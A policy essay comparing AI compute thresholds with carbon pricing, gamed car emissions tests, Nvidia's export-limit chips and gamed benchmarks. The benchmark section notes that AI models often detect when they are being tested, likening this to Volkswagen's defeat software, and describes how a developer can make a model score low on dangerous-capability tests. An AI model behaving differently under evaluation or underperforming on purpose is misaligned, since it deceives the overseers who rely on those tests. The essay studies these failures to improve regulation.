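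There are reasonable arguments for both approaches. New risks should appear first at the frontier, and defenders may have learned to cope with older capabilities by the time they become widespread. For instance, software companies can fix the flaws that an older model can find. But people do not become resistant to a pathogen as the instructions for making it get older. A threshold that follows the frontier therefore makes more sense for cyberattacks and unfamiliar forms of misbehaviour, while one that falls with efficiency makes more sense for biological weapons, and a single number cannot do both.

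The law could avoid the wait for legislators by automatically dividing the threshold by g every year, much as governments adjust pensions for inflation. But estimates of g differ twentyfold, whereas statisticians broadly agree on inflation. After two years, a threshold indexed at 60 would be 400 times lower than one indexed at 3. An index would be more credible if a public body tested models every year and set the threshold from the smallest training run that had reached a chosen level of ability. That body would need developers to report their compute.

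### Capability triggers and company-wide rules

The most direct fix is to base duties on what a model can do. McCandlish argues that rules should consider models' capabilities and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a single training run. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed SB 53, had already described compute as an "initial filter" that needs support from risk evaluations and evidence about a model's effects.

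A capability trigger would not drift as algorithms improve. But nobody can test a model before it exists, which is the problem that led lawmakers to choose compute. A developer that runs its own tests also has a reason to prefer a low score. A compute threshold could still determine who must test, provided it is low enough to include most models that could plausibly reach the trigger.

Pretraining loss is a possible middle course, because developers already measure it and can predict it before a run ends. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, responded by publishing the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research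 tool but sees several drawbacks in using it as a limit. For example, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a developer could make a model much more capable after pretraining without changing its loss. Loss also depends on the text used to measure it, so a regulator would have to make every company use the same text.

Rules can also apply to a company instead of a model. SB 53 uses revenue to identify large developers, and AB 1 would use research spending. Both figures reflect a company's overall effort, and neither falls just because training becomes more efficient, since a company that saves compute on one model usually uses it on the next. A company-wide rule can also cover models that a developer never sells. But it misses a small firm that cheaply reproduces a dangerous capability, which efficient algorithms make more likely. Companies could also dispute what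 counts as frontier research, much as they choose the boundaries of their carbon inventories.

AB 1 uses compute to identify frontier developers and spending to decide which of them have the most duties, so a company that spends billions but keeps every training run below 10^25 operations would apparently escape both tests. The November report goes further in one respect by recommending baseline state standards for all AI developers. Such standards would not erode, but they would have to be light enough for a student project to meet, or they would burden many people who pose no danger.

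A sensible combination of rules would require a few cheap tests for models above a low compute threshold, impose heavier duties for models that do well in those tests, and add a company-wide rule for the largest developers. This would resemble China's current use of both emissions intensity and total emissions, where each measure covers a gap left by the other.

### Drift, so far without exploitation

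Fixed thresholds are eroding through drift rather than gaming. Developers would look for better algorithms even if no AI law existed, because efficiency lets them build a stronger model for the same money. Anthropic's conduct also fits drift better than gaming. A company that had kept its training runs small to avoid regulation would be unlikely to announce that and ask for a threshold that covers them.

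No developer is publicly known to have chosen the size of a training run to stay below 10^26 operations. This is only weakly reassuring, because most training totals are secret and McCandlish's statement is an exception. Developers also benefit from drift without doing anything, so the first sign of exploitation may be lobbying. If a company knew its most capable model had fallen below the threshold and argued against changing the threshold without disclosing this, it would be acting much like the oil and gas companies that asked regulators to keep a methane count they had reason to think was too low.

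## Designing to the test: car emissions, chip limits and AI benchmarks

If fixed compute thresholds erode, the obvious alternative is to test what models can do. But a test covers only a small set of conditions, usually known in advance. A manufacturer can tune a product to do well under those conditions without making it better in use. European carmakers did this for years in the tests that produced their official carbon dioxide figures.

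### How a car gets its official figure

Before a new model goes on sale in Europe, a laboratory tests an example on rollers that work like a treadmill. A professional driver follows a fixed series of speeds and accelerations while instruments collect the exhaust. Technicians also let the car coast to measure how much drag the rollers should imitate. The result, in grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, appears on the car's label and in its advertising. It also counts towards the carmaker's fleet average, which EU law limits, and in many countries it affects the buyer's tax.

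Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, describe how carmakers could lower their cars' measured emissions under the test that Europe used until 2017. The rules did not expressly forbid submitting modified cars, and firms removed optional equipment to save weight, took off side mirrors and roof racks, taped over bodywork seams and over-inflated the tyres. They could also tune an engine to be most efficient at exactly the test speeds. The testing laboratories were separate companies, but carmakers paid them, as offset developers pay their auditors.

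Researchers measure the effect as a gap:

gap = (emissions on the road − official emissions) ÷ official emissions

Suppose the official average for new cars falls from 160 to 120 grams per kilometre, while the gap between official and on-road emissions grows from 10% to 40%. The official figure falls by 40 grams, or 25%, but on-road emissions fall by only 8 grams, from 176 to 168, which is less than 5%. A constant percentage gap would do much less damage, since regulators could allow for it and a 25% cut in the official figure would still mean a 25% cut on the road.

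In Europe the gap did grow, from 4% for cars first registered in 2001 to about 37% for those registered in 2016, according to *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), a report from the International Council on Clean Transportation.

### Who gained from the false savings

The timing suggests that regulation was the main cause. The same test had been used for consumer labels and for limits on other pollutants for roughly a decade, and the gap had stayed small. In 2007 the EU announced a binding limit on each carmaker's average, to be enforced from 2012. No carmaker met the limit at the time, and one that left its cars unchanged would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. Several countries also began taxing cars by their official emissions.

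Reynaert and Sallee measured the gap between official and actual fuel use with records from a Dutch fuel-card company, covering more than 250,000 drivers over twelve years. Drivers entered their mileage each time they filled up, so the researchers could work out how much fuel each model used on the road. The gap was small and fairly stable for cars built before 2007, but averaged over 50% for the 2014 model year. About 65% of the official improvement since the policy began was false. The researchers valued the missing reductions across Europe at $1.2 billion a year, at $40 a tonne, which implies 30 million tonnes a year.

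Most of these drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically. That could overstate the gap in every year, but it would explain the gap's growth only if their habits had changed just as the rules arrived. The increase was also similar for all carmakers.

Car buyers seem to have gained from carmakers' gaming of the test. Gaming was cheaper than meeting the limit honestly, and carmakers passed on part of the saving through lower prices. False labels can lead buyers to choose the wrong car, but in Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, the gain from lower prices was about ten times as large as the loss from bad choices, even when buyers were completely fooled. If there had been no limit to meet, gaming would have harmed buyers, because carmakers would have charged more for cars that only seemed economical.

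Gaming harmed everyone affected by the extra emissions. Reynaert and Sallee do not claim that it was good for society, except where a rule is too strict to begin with. Their simulations suggest that gaming spread because the policy roughly tripled what a single firm could gain by gaming while all its rivals stayed honest.

### A better test and a bad assumption

In 2017 the EU began to introduce a new test, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). Its driving cycle is longer and faster than before, and its results take optional equipment into account. According to the European Commission, national authorities must also test cars already on the road to check their official figures. Since 2021, new cars have carried on-board meters that record their fuel use and distance travelled. The latest dataset from the European Environment Agency (EEA) covers 9.9 million cars and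 vans.

For cars without a plug, the new test closed much of the gap between official and real-world figures. Using the meters, Díaz and colleagues found a gap of 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. German drivers' own logs gave only 11 to 12%. CarExpert's *The green tech that's more than three times dirtier* reports the Commission's first calculation as 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesels, which is higher but still about half the gap under the old test. The estimates differ by method and sample, and the slight upward trend is worth watching.

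The new test did much worse with plug-in hybrids, which have both an engine and a battery that owners can charge from the mains. Their official figure depends on the "utility factor", an assumption about how much of the distance they cover on electricity. Roughly:

official emissions = (1 − utility factor) × emissions when running on the engine

Suppose a plug-in hybrid emits 160 grams per kilometre when running on its engine. If regulators assume it runs on electricity 85% of the time, its official figure is 24 grams. If the owner seldom charges it and the true share is 25%, it emits 120 grams, five times the official figure.

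| Plug-in hybrids first registered in | Emissions on the road compared with the official figure |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 3.7 times |
| 2022 | 4.2 times |
| 2023 | 5.0 times |
| 2024 | 6.0 times |

The first three figures come from Díaz and colleagues, and the last comes from *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* by T&E, a group that campaigns for cleaner transport. T&E found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted 145 grams per kilometre on the road but only 24 in the official test. Ordinary combustion cars emitted 169, so plug-in hybrids actually emitted 14% less.

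Carmakers could get this result without altering the test cars. The utility factor began as a mistaken assumption about drivers, much like a poor emission factor, but it made plug-in hybrids an unusually cheap way to meet the fleet limit. According to Díaz and colleagues, official emissions from new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while emissions on the road fell by about 15%. Excluding zero-emission cars, official emissions fell by 16% and on-road emissions by 1%.

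The EU planned to lower the utility factor on 29 November 2026. The day before, the Commission proposed postponing the change until 2030, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). The delay would apply only to cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres, and the member states or the European Parliament could still object. The Commission says the delay would give manufacturers time to invest in better vehicles and would favour those with longer ranges. The main problem is that owners charge their cars less often than the formula assumes, although a longer range makes more electric driving possible. The Commission promises regular updates from 2030, based on real driving.

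The Commission must also publish a method by the end of 2026 for using data from the meters to adjust each carmaker's average emissions from 2030, according to the EEA. Díaz and colleagues propose starting as early as 2027 and lowering a carmaker's target when the gap between its test results and real-world emissions grows, so a firm would gain nothing by improving its test result without improving its cars.

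### Crowding beside a line

A fleet average gives a carmaker some reason to cut emissions by even a gram. Rules with steps instead create what economists call bunching, where products cluster just on the favourable side of a threshold.

The standard example comes from Japan, where fuel-economy targets drop in steps as cars get heavier. Suppose cars under 1,200 kilograms must travel 19 kilometres per litre, and all others only 17. A 1,190-kilogram car that travels 18 kilometres per litre fails. If the manufacturer adds 10 kilograms, the car passes, even though it now burns slightly more fuel and does slightly more damage in a crash.

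Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for such cars in the distribution of weights. Without the steps, the number of cars should change smoothly from one weight to the next. If we would expect 100 cars in each narrow band around a threshold, but 60 sit just below it and 140 just above, manufacturers have probably moved about 40 across it. Ito and Sallee found large distortions in weight, and in an early draft they put the share of vehicles at the steps at 10%.

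The method is useful because nobody has to prove what a manufacturer intended. But it needs many products with known measurements. Even if AI developers published their training compute, they train so few large models that one or two runs slightly below 10^25 operations would prove little.

### Chips built for the export limits

AI chips do have published specifications, and they provide the clearest observed case of an AI company designing around a threshold. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* describes a test that restricted a chip only if it reached both a data-transfer speed of 600 gigabytes a second and a processing speed of 600 trillion simple operations a second. Transfer speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange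 results. A manufacturer could avoid the restriction by lowering either speed below its limit.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lowered the transfer speed. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* reports that within about a month Nvidia was selling Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip that transferred data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. That is a third below the limit, so the A800 was not as close to its limit as the Japanese cars were to theirs. The A800 kept the A100's processing speed. Nvidia later made the H800 from its newer H100 by cutting the transfer speed by about half. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* names Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent among the H800's users.

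All of this was legal and public. Nvidia said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that customers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls*. The slower transfer was a real but modest handicap, and engineers had to write software to work around it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, the BIS, believed such chips could offer "nearly comparable" training capability. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

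The BIS rewrote the test in October 2023. It dropped transfer speed and restricted any data-centre chip that passed either of two limits, one on total processing performance and a new one on performance density:

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The density limit was meant to stop customers from buying a larger number of weaker chips. CSET suggests that officials wanted to restrict data-centre chips with as little as a third of the original performance limit, but that lowering that limit alone would also have caught old chips and gaming cards. Density separates modern designs from old ones. The BIS set the density limit at 5.92, just below the A100's 6.04, according to Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023). It also required exporters of chips in a zone below the main limits to notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether to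 require a licence (BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023)).

Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* reported that the new rule was expected to end sales of both chips to China. Nvidia then designed new chips that were much closer to the limits.

| Chip for the Chinese market | What the rule counted | Chip's value | Line |
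|---|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022) | Data-transfer speed, gigabytes a second | 400 | 600 |
| RTX 4090 D, a gaming card (2023) | Total processing performance | About 4,700 | 4,800 |
| H20 (2024) | Total processing performance | 2,368 | 2,400 |

The threshold that mattered for the H20 was the lower edge of the notification zone, and the chip was also slightly below the zone's density limit. The H20 had less than a sixth of the H100's processing performance, so this time the rule did force a large cut in the performance it counted. But the rule did not count memory speed, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. That made the chip well suited to running trained models, which was becoming a more important use of chips.

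In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The government relented in July, and in August agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. A January 2026 rule allowed officials to consider licences case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 limit. The January change was a political decision about how much to sell to China and had little to do with how to measure a chip.

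The BIS closed the first gap in a year, which is quick compared with fixes in carbon accounting. Anyone could read the A800's specifications and see what Nvidia had done, and the agency could change the rule without waiting for Congress. A regulator overseeing a training run in California would seldom have either advantage.

### How a benchmark score can mislead

Developers can raise a benchmark score without improving a model, much as carmakers did in the laboratory.

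The simplest way is to train on the test questions, which researchers call contamination. It often happens by accident, because many benchmarks are on the public web, where developers collect their training data. Suppose a model can really solve 60% of a benchmark's problems but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them. Its score will be:

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%

In 2024, Zhang, Da and colleagues at the company Scale AI measured the effect by writing new problems to match a well-known test of school arithmetic. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, though the leading models showed little difference. Developers can filter out exact copies of test questions, but paraphrases and translations are harder to find. A developer can also train heavily on similar problems without copying any, much as a carmaker can tune an engine to the speeds in the test.

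The second way is to enter many versions and publish only the best score. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site had let a few large companies test versions privately and choose which scores to publish. Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

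If 27 equally capable versions receive scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after release should gradually remove that error, but they will not remove the advantage of picking the version whose style appeals most to the site's visitors, which may have little to do with ability.

Large companies also received more of the site's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable parameters shared 29.7%. In an experiment, training on such data raised a model's performance on a related test by up to 112% in relative terms. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and defended testing before release as a service open to all developers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies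 they criticised, but the operators did not dispute that private testing took place.

Meta also provided the closest parallel to removing a car's mirrors for an emissions test. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, ranked second on the site. The version that people could download ranked far lower when the site tested it.

A third problem, saturation, can arise without gaming. Once most models score near the maximum, a test no longer shows which is better. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020 and GPT-4 about 86% in 2023. Later models clustered around 90%. Part of the remaining gap to 100% was noise; Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of the questions contained errors.

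How saturation would affect a legal threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. If a given score marks a dangerous ability, the threshold still works when many models pass it, because each of them has the ability. But the EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and a saturated test cannot identify those models.

A product can also behave differently under test. Volkswagen's illegal software, which American regulators exposed in 2015, detected when a car was undergoing a laboratory emissions test and ran the full nitrogen oxide controls only then. AI models often detect when they are being tested, even though nobody designed them to, so their behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to their behaviour in use.

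### When a low score is better

In all these examples the scores are too high, because developers have mostly used benchmarks to attract customers and investors. A rule that adds duties above a certain score would instead give developers a reason to want their models to do badly.

A low score is much easier to arrange. A developer can give the model little time, no tools or a badly written prompt, or test a version trained to refuse dangerous questions. A high score is fairly good evidence of ability once contamination is ruled out, but a low score may only mean that the testers made little effort to bring out what the model can do.

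The EU gave carmakers a reason to overstate emissions rather than understate them when it decided to set its 2025 limits as a percentage below the results of the new test. Higher results would make those limits easier to meet. In 2018 the Commission found signs that some carmakers were declaring higher emissions than they had measured, and lawmakers responded by basing the limits on the measured values.

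AI developers face a constraint on gaming tests that carmakers did not. A low emissions figure pleased both regulators and customers, but a developer that advertises its model as an expert programmer will have trouble persuading a regulator that the model is poor at finding flaws in software. This constraint is weaker for abilities that few customers ask about, such as planning work with dangerous viruses.

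Few laws depend on benchmarks so far. In the EU, they are only one of several criteria for designating a model. Perhaps the most direct reward for a low score under current law is that a provider above the EU's compute threshold can use it to argue for an exemption. The American state laws have no benchmark threshold, but many of the frameworks that large developers must follow rely on tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

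### Which car defences would work for AI

| Defence | Counterpart for cars | Against scores that are too high | Against scores that are too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret test questions | Road tests for nitrogen oxides, with no fixed series of speeds | Strong | Weak |
| Independent testers | Authorities' checks on cars already in use | Strong if they test the version on sale | Strong if they have full access and enough time |
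| Data from real use | On-board fuel meters | Strong | Partial |

Keeping test questions secret prevents memorisation, but it does little against a developer that wants its model to fail the test. Secret questions also become less secure with use, because a tester who sends them to a model on the developer's servers has to trust the developer not to keep them. It is therefore safest to use each set only a few times.

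Independent testers can deal with both incentives if they choose which version to test. In European checks on cars in use, for example, the authorities test a car that a customer has driven rather than one the manufacturer prepared. An AI tester would need the model that customers use, to catch inflated scores. To find out what the model can do at its most dangerous, the tester would also need a version without the usual refusals, which normally only the developer can provide.

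Data from real use have done the most to expose the problem in cars, because no carmaker can prepare eight million vehicles for a test. AI companies have usage records for the models they run themselves, and these could show whether a model completes customers' tasks as reliably as its benchmark scores imply. The records are less useful for assessing danger. A fuel meter measures what the law limits, whereas a year without a disaster may mean only that no capable attacker has tried yet.

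The EEA also publishes each year's meter data only in the following year. That delay is acceptable for cars that stay on the road for fifteen years or more, but many AI models would have been replaced by the time the data came out.

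## Whether gamed carbon rules still cut emissions, and what follows for AI thresholds

European carmakers gamed their emissions test for years, but about a third of the official improvement was still real. Judging whether a rule was worth having therefore requires comparing actual emissions with an estimate of what they would have been without it, rather than only measuring the size of its loopholes. Economists have now made this comparison for 21 carbon pricing schemes.

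### What carbon prices achieved

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) screened 16,748 articles and kept 80 that estimated how a carbon tax or trading scheme had changed emissions. Introducing a carbon price reduced emissions by 10.4% on average (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 11.9%). In the 17 schemes where the reduction was statistically significant, it ranged from 5 to 21%.

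These figures are probably somewhat too high, because journals prefer to publish clear results. When the researchers kept only the estimates with enough statistical power, about 30% of the total, the average fell to 6.8%. They also judged that 46% of the studies had a medium or high risk of bias, but leaving those out barely changed the average.

Several of these schemes seem to have cut emissions despite well-known weaknesses. The table gives the estimates before the correction for publication bias.

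| Scheme | Known weakness | Average price per tonne | Estimated cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU emissions trading system | Surplus allowances and poor offset credits | $20 | 7.3% |
| Chinese regional pilots | Firms moved investment and emissions to other regions | Under $8 | 13.1% |
| Power market in the north-eastern US states | Roughly half of the cut leaked to neighbouring states | $3 | 21% |

The American figure needs the most caution. The scheme began just as shale gas was becoming cheap, and a price of $3 can hardly explain a 21% cut by itself. States in the scheme reduced their emissions considerably more than states outside it, but with a leakage rate of 50%, the net cut would be only about 10%.

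Schemes with higher carbon prices did not cut emissions more than schemes with lower ones. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues suggest that emissions are cheaper to cut in China than in Europe, and that even a low price can convince firms that a government is serious. They still expect a higher price to cut emissions further within any one country.

The average leaves out most of the world's carbon prices. Researchers had evaluated only 20 of the 73 schemes operating in 2023, and the others may have worked less well. The review also excluded offset schemes, which have the worst record in carbon accounting.

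### The European trading system

Governments at first issued too many allowances for the EU system, and the price stayed around €5 for much of the 2010s. Many observers concluded that the system was doing very little.

Bayer and Aklin (2020) tested that conclusion in *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices*. They used emissions from sectors outside the system to predict what the covered sectors would have emitted without it. From 2008 to 2016, the covered sectors emitted 11.5% less than predicted (confidence interval 5.4 to 16.9%). The reduction was about 1.2 billion tonnes, or 3.8% of the EU's total emissions in those years.

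The main reason for doubt is the 2008 financial crisis, which struck just as the gap opened and may have hurt heavy industry more than the comparison sectors. The statistical model allows for such differences, though perhaps not fully. However, the comparison sectors were also subject to some climate rules, which would make the estimate too low.

Firms may have cut emissions despite cheap allowances because they expected the system to last and become stricter. A power station runs for decades, so its owner has to consider future prices as well as today's. Firms that planned for higher prices were right, as the average auction price in 2025 was €73.43, according to ICAP's *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*.

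Bayer and Aklin draw no conclusion about worldwide emissions, because production could have moved abroad. Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, looked for this shift among French manufacturers. They matched firms in the trading system with similar firms outside it and compared them before and after 2005. Relative to the unregulated firms, regulated firms cut their emissions by 14% in the first trading period and 16% in the second.

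They invested in cleaner equipment, and their output and employment did not measurably fall. They also did not import more inputs, choose inputs that had caused more emissions, or replace their own fuel with purchased electricity, so the cuts probably reduced global emissions as well as France's.

Results from other countries are less encouraging. Colmer and colleagues cite studies that found emissions cuts in Norway, no cuts in Germany, and a fall only in emissions intensity in Lithuania. All of these results, like those of the earlier leakage studies, come from the years of low prices and free allowances.

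### How offset credits weakened the cap

Until 2020, European firms could also use offset credits from the Kyoto schemes. Sandbag's *Help or Hindrance* (2012) counted 555 million credits used between 2008 and 2011. The European Commission's *Updated information on Exchange and International Credit Use in the EU ETS* (2015) reported that firms exchanged another 387 million for allowances between March 2014 and April 2015. Firms therefore used at least 942 million credits, not counting the years in between.

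If only 16% of the credits were real, as in the sample that Probst and colleagues studied, about 790 million of them represented no cut in emissions. That doesn't reduce the 1.2 billion tonnes that the trading system saved. Bayer and Aklin calculated that saving by comparing actual European emissions with an estimate of emissions without the system, and actual emissions already include anything extra that the credits allowed. The 790 million tonnes are roughly how much the false credits raised the cap, compared with the same trading system without credits.

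Not all of that extra room turned into emissions. Sandbag pointed out that firms had an incentive to hand in cheap credits first and save their allowances for later, and the EU has since cancelled many surplus allowances. The 16% may also be too low for Europe, because firms there used many credits from destroying industrial gases, and those for destroying HFC-23 were considerably better than average.

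### Wasted subsidies and permits to emit

The damage from false credits depends on what buyers do with them, as Indian wind power shows. *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,346 Indian wind farms, 476 of which the Clean Development Mechanism had approved for credits. The researchers looked for approved farms that were larger, windier and closer to the grid than an unsubsidised farm in the same state and year, and so should have been more profitable.

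For example, developers completed two wind farms about ten miles apart in Gujarat in 2011. The one at Jangi had a capacity of 91.8 megawatts and received credits. The one at Surajbari had only 7.5 megawatts, less wind and a longer connection to the grid, yet its developer built it without credits.

By this test, 257 of the 476 approved farms would have gone ahead anyway. They accounted for 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind power. Both figures are minimums, since other farms may also have been profitable but had no suitable neighbour to compare them with. Choosing projects by lottery would have given fewer credits to farms that clearly didn't need them.

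Polluters bought these developers' credits and could then emit more themselves. If a government had paid the developers from taxes instead, it would have wasted money without adding to emissions. Calel and colleagues estimate that the credits raised global emissions by 28 million tonnes, assuming the buyers used them all. To make up for this, the other approved farms would have had to cut 2.12 tonnes for every credit they received. That would mean they had also prompted about half of the wind capacity that India built without credits.

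The same arithmetic applies to any batch of credits:

net change in emissions = tonnes permitted − tonnes really cut

Suppose that 16 of 100 credits are real.

| Tonnes | All 100 credits permit a tonne | No credit permits anything |
|---|---|---|
| Real reduction | −16 | −16 |
| Extra emissions permitted | +100 | 0 |
| Net change | +84 | −16 |

The projects perform equally poorly in both columns. If nobody uses the credits as permits to emit, they are an expensive way to cut 16 tonnes. They raise net emissions once buyers use more than 16 of them to justify emissions they would otherwise have avoided.

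This largely explains why carbon rules have a mixed record. A carbon price with loopholes still pushes the firms it covers to cut emissions, while firms that escape it mostly carry on as before. An offset credit lets its buyer emit more than the limit would otherwise allow, so a false credit raises total emissions.

A subsidy for cutting emissions can occasionally raise them, even if it doesn't permit anyone to emit more. *Paying to Pollute* (Chen, Ryan and Xu, 2025) studied Chinese manufacturers that sold credits for projects such as recovering waste heat. The firms had forecast that their emissions would fall by 20%, but emissions rose by 49% over four years. About 70% of the rise was because fast-growing firms were more likely to take part. The rest, around 15 percentage points, came from the projects themselves, which made the firms more efficient and helped them expand. Some of that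 growth may have replaced production at dirtier firms, so the effect on China's total emissions is less certain.

The EU has decided to let international credits back in. Bart, writing for the Environmental Defense Fund, says a March 2026 amendment sets a target of cutting net emissions by 90% from 1990 levels by 2040. Credits may supply up to five percentage points of that cut after 2036. If the EU used all five and only 16% of the credits were real, the true cut would be just under 86%. *Article 6 credits in the EU ETS 1* (2026), from the German environment agency Umweltbundesamt, argues that if credits return to the trading system, an intermediary should manage them instead of each polluter buying its own. Polluters have little reason to pay extra for quality, whereas an intermediary could reject poor credits.

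### What a compute threshold permits

We can tell which kind of rule an AI threshold is by asking whether it allows anything that would otherwise be forbidden. Compute thresholds mostly do not. Training a model with 9 × 10^25 operations gives a developer no duties under California's SB 53, but it gave none before the law existed either. Gaming and drift make the law less effective, so dangerous models more often go unexamined, but the law has not made those models more dangerous.

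Some company policies do grant permission, because the competitor clauses described earlier let a developer weaken its own safeguards when a rival has weaker ones. If the developer misjudged the rival, it would remove protection it had promised, much as a false credit lets its buyer exceed a limit. The EU's Code of Practice also grants exemptions for models "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, though under stricter conditions.

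The law can also reward a developer for meeting a standard. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. This saves effort if the standard is good, but makes it harder for the regulator to demand more if the standard is weak or out of date.

Protection from lawsuits would be a larger reward. The first version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have given developers of certified AI systems a defence against claims for injury or property damage. With such a defence, a lenient certifier would both fail to catch a dangerous system and remove one of the developer's existing reasons to be careful.

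A threshold might affect lawsuits even if legislators never intended it to. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that American courts could use training compute to judge whether a developer should have foreseen a harm, because more compute generally means a more capable model. A developer could argue in its defence that its model was below the threshold, so legislators did not expect it to be dangerous. Legislators can prevent this by stating in the statute that being below the threshold is not evidence of safety.

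The closest thing in AI law to an offset credit is pre-emption, in which one law overrides others. SB 53 overrides Californian city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but this matters little because few cities would write such rules. A federal law that overrode state laws could matter much more. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

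Suppose Congress set a threshold of 10^26 operations and barred states from regulating any model, including those below it. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would escape both federal duties and any stricter state law, such as the one California is considering. Developers would gain far more from gaming the federal threshold, and drift would enlarge the group of models that nobody could regulate. Congress could avoid this by overriding state rules only for models that its own law covers.

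The last possible reward is public reassurance. When Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, he warned that a law covering only the largest models could create "a false sense of security". People might trust a small model more because a safety law exists, or legislators might think they had dealt with the problem. Nobody has measured either effect. SB 53 did not lead to complacency in California, where the state proposed stronger rules within about a year.

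### What the thresholds have produced so far

The number of models the thresholds now cover is uncertain, because Epoch AI's count of at least 30 above 10^25 operations dates from June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would be above that threshold and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and that the number added each year would keep rising. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations, which suggests that the forecast of 81 may be too high.

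Even far fewer models would keep regulators busy. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when the European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. If the forecast for 10^25 is right and staffing stays the same, each person would have more than four models to follow, though many of them would be old.

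The clearest result so far is published safety frameworks, but the laws are only partly responsible for them. Thirteen AI organisations had published frameworks by October 2025, before California's duties took effect, and many had promised to do so at an international summit in Seoul the year before. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 is better evidence that the laws have an effect, because the company wrote it to meet Californian and EU requirements.

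SB 53 also makes a large developer's framework enforceable. The developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking it, whereas a company can abandon a voluntary promise whenever it likes. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

Incident reporting has produced less public information. The best-known incident of the year, the break-in at Hugging Face, did not meet California's reporting test, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Starting in January 2027, the state's emergency office must produce anonymised summaries of reported incidents. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report, concludes that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

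There is also little enforcement to assess. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for only four months, and investigations of large technology companies usually take longer. New York's and Illinois's laws have not yet taken effect.

No study has measured whether any compute threshold has prevented harm. Frameworks and reports show that companies are doing something, but a company can write an excellent framework without making its models safer. The methods used to measure the effect of carbon rules would be hard to apply to AI. The EU trading system covers around 12,000 plants that report their emissions every year, so Colmer and colleagues could find similar firms outside it for comparison. Few companies train frontier models, they became subject to the laws at the same time, and the disasters that worry legislators are rare.

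Researchers could still measure intermediate steps. They could check whether developers test models just above a threshold more thoroughly than models just below it, or whether outside evaluators find fewer serious faults after a law takes effect. Both checks would require developers to disclose more about their compute and testing than they do now.

### Compute as a first filter

Without evidence on harm, the case for compute thresholds rests on argument. Heim and Koessler (2024) make the fullest defence in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, partly because risk also depends on who uses a model and how well society can defend itself.

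They propose matching the duty to the quality of the proxy. A crude measure such as compute should trigger duties that cost developers little, such as notifying the government and testing the model. The test results can then determine which expensive safeguards the developer needs. Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, first checks whether a pollutant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the ecological risk in detail only if it does.

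Capability tests and user counts may reflect the actual risk better than compute does, but Heim and Koessler point out that both come too late to serve as a first filter. They would allow some precautions based on compute alone, such as protecting a model from theft during training, as long as developers can drop them if later tests show they are unnecessary.

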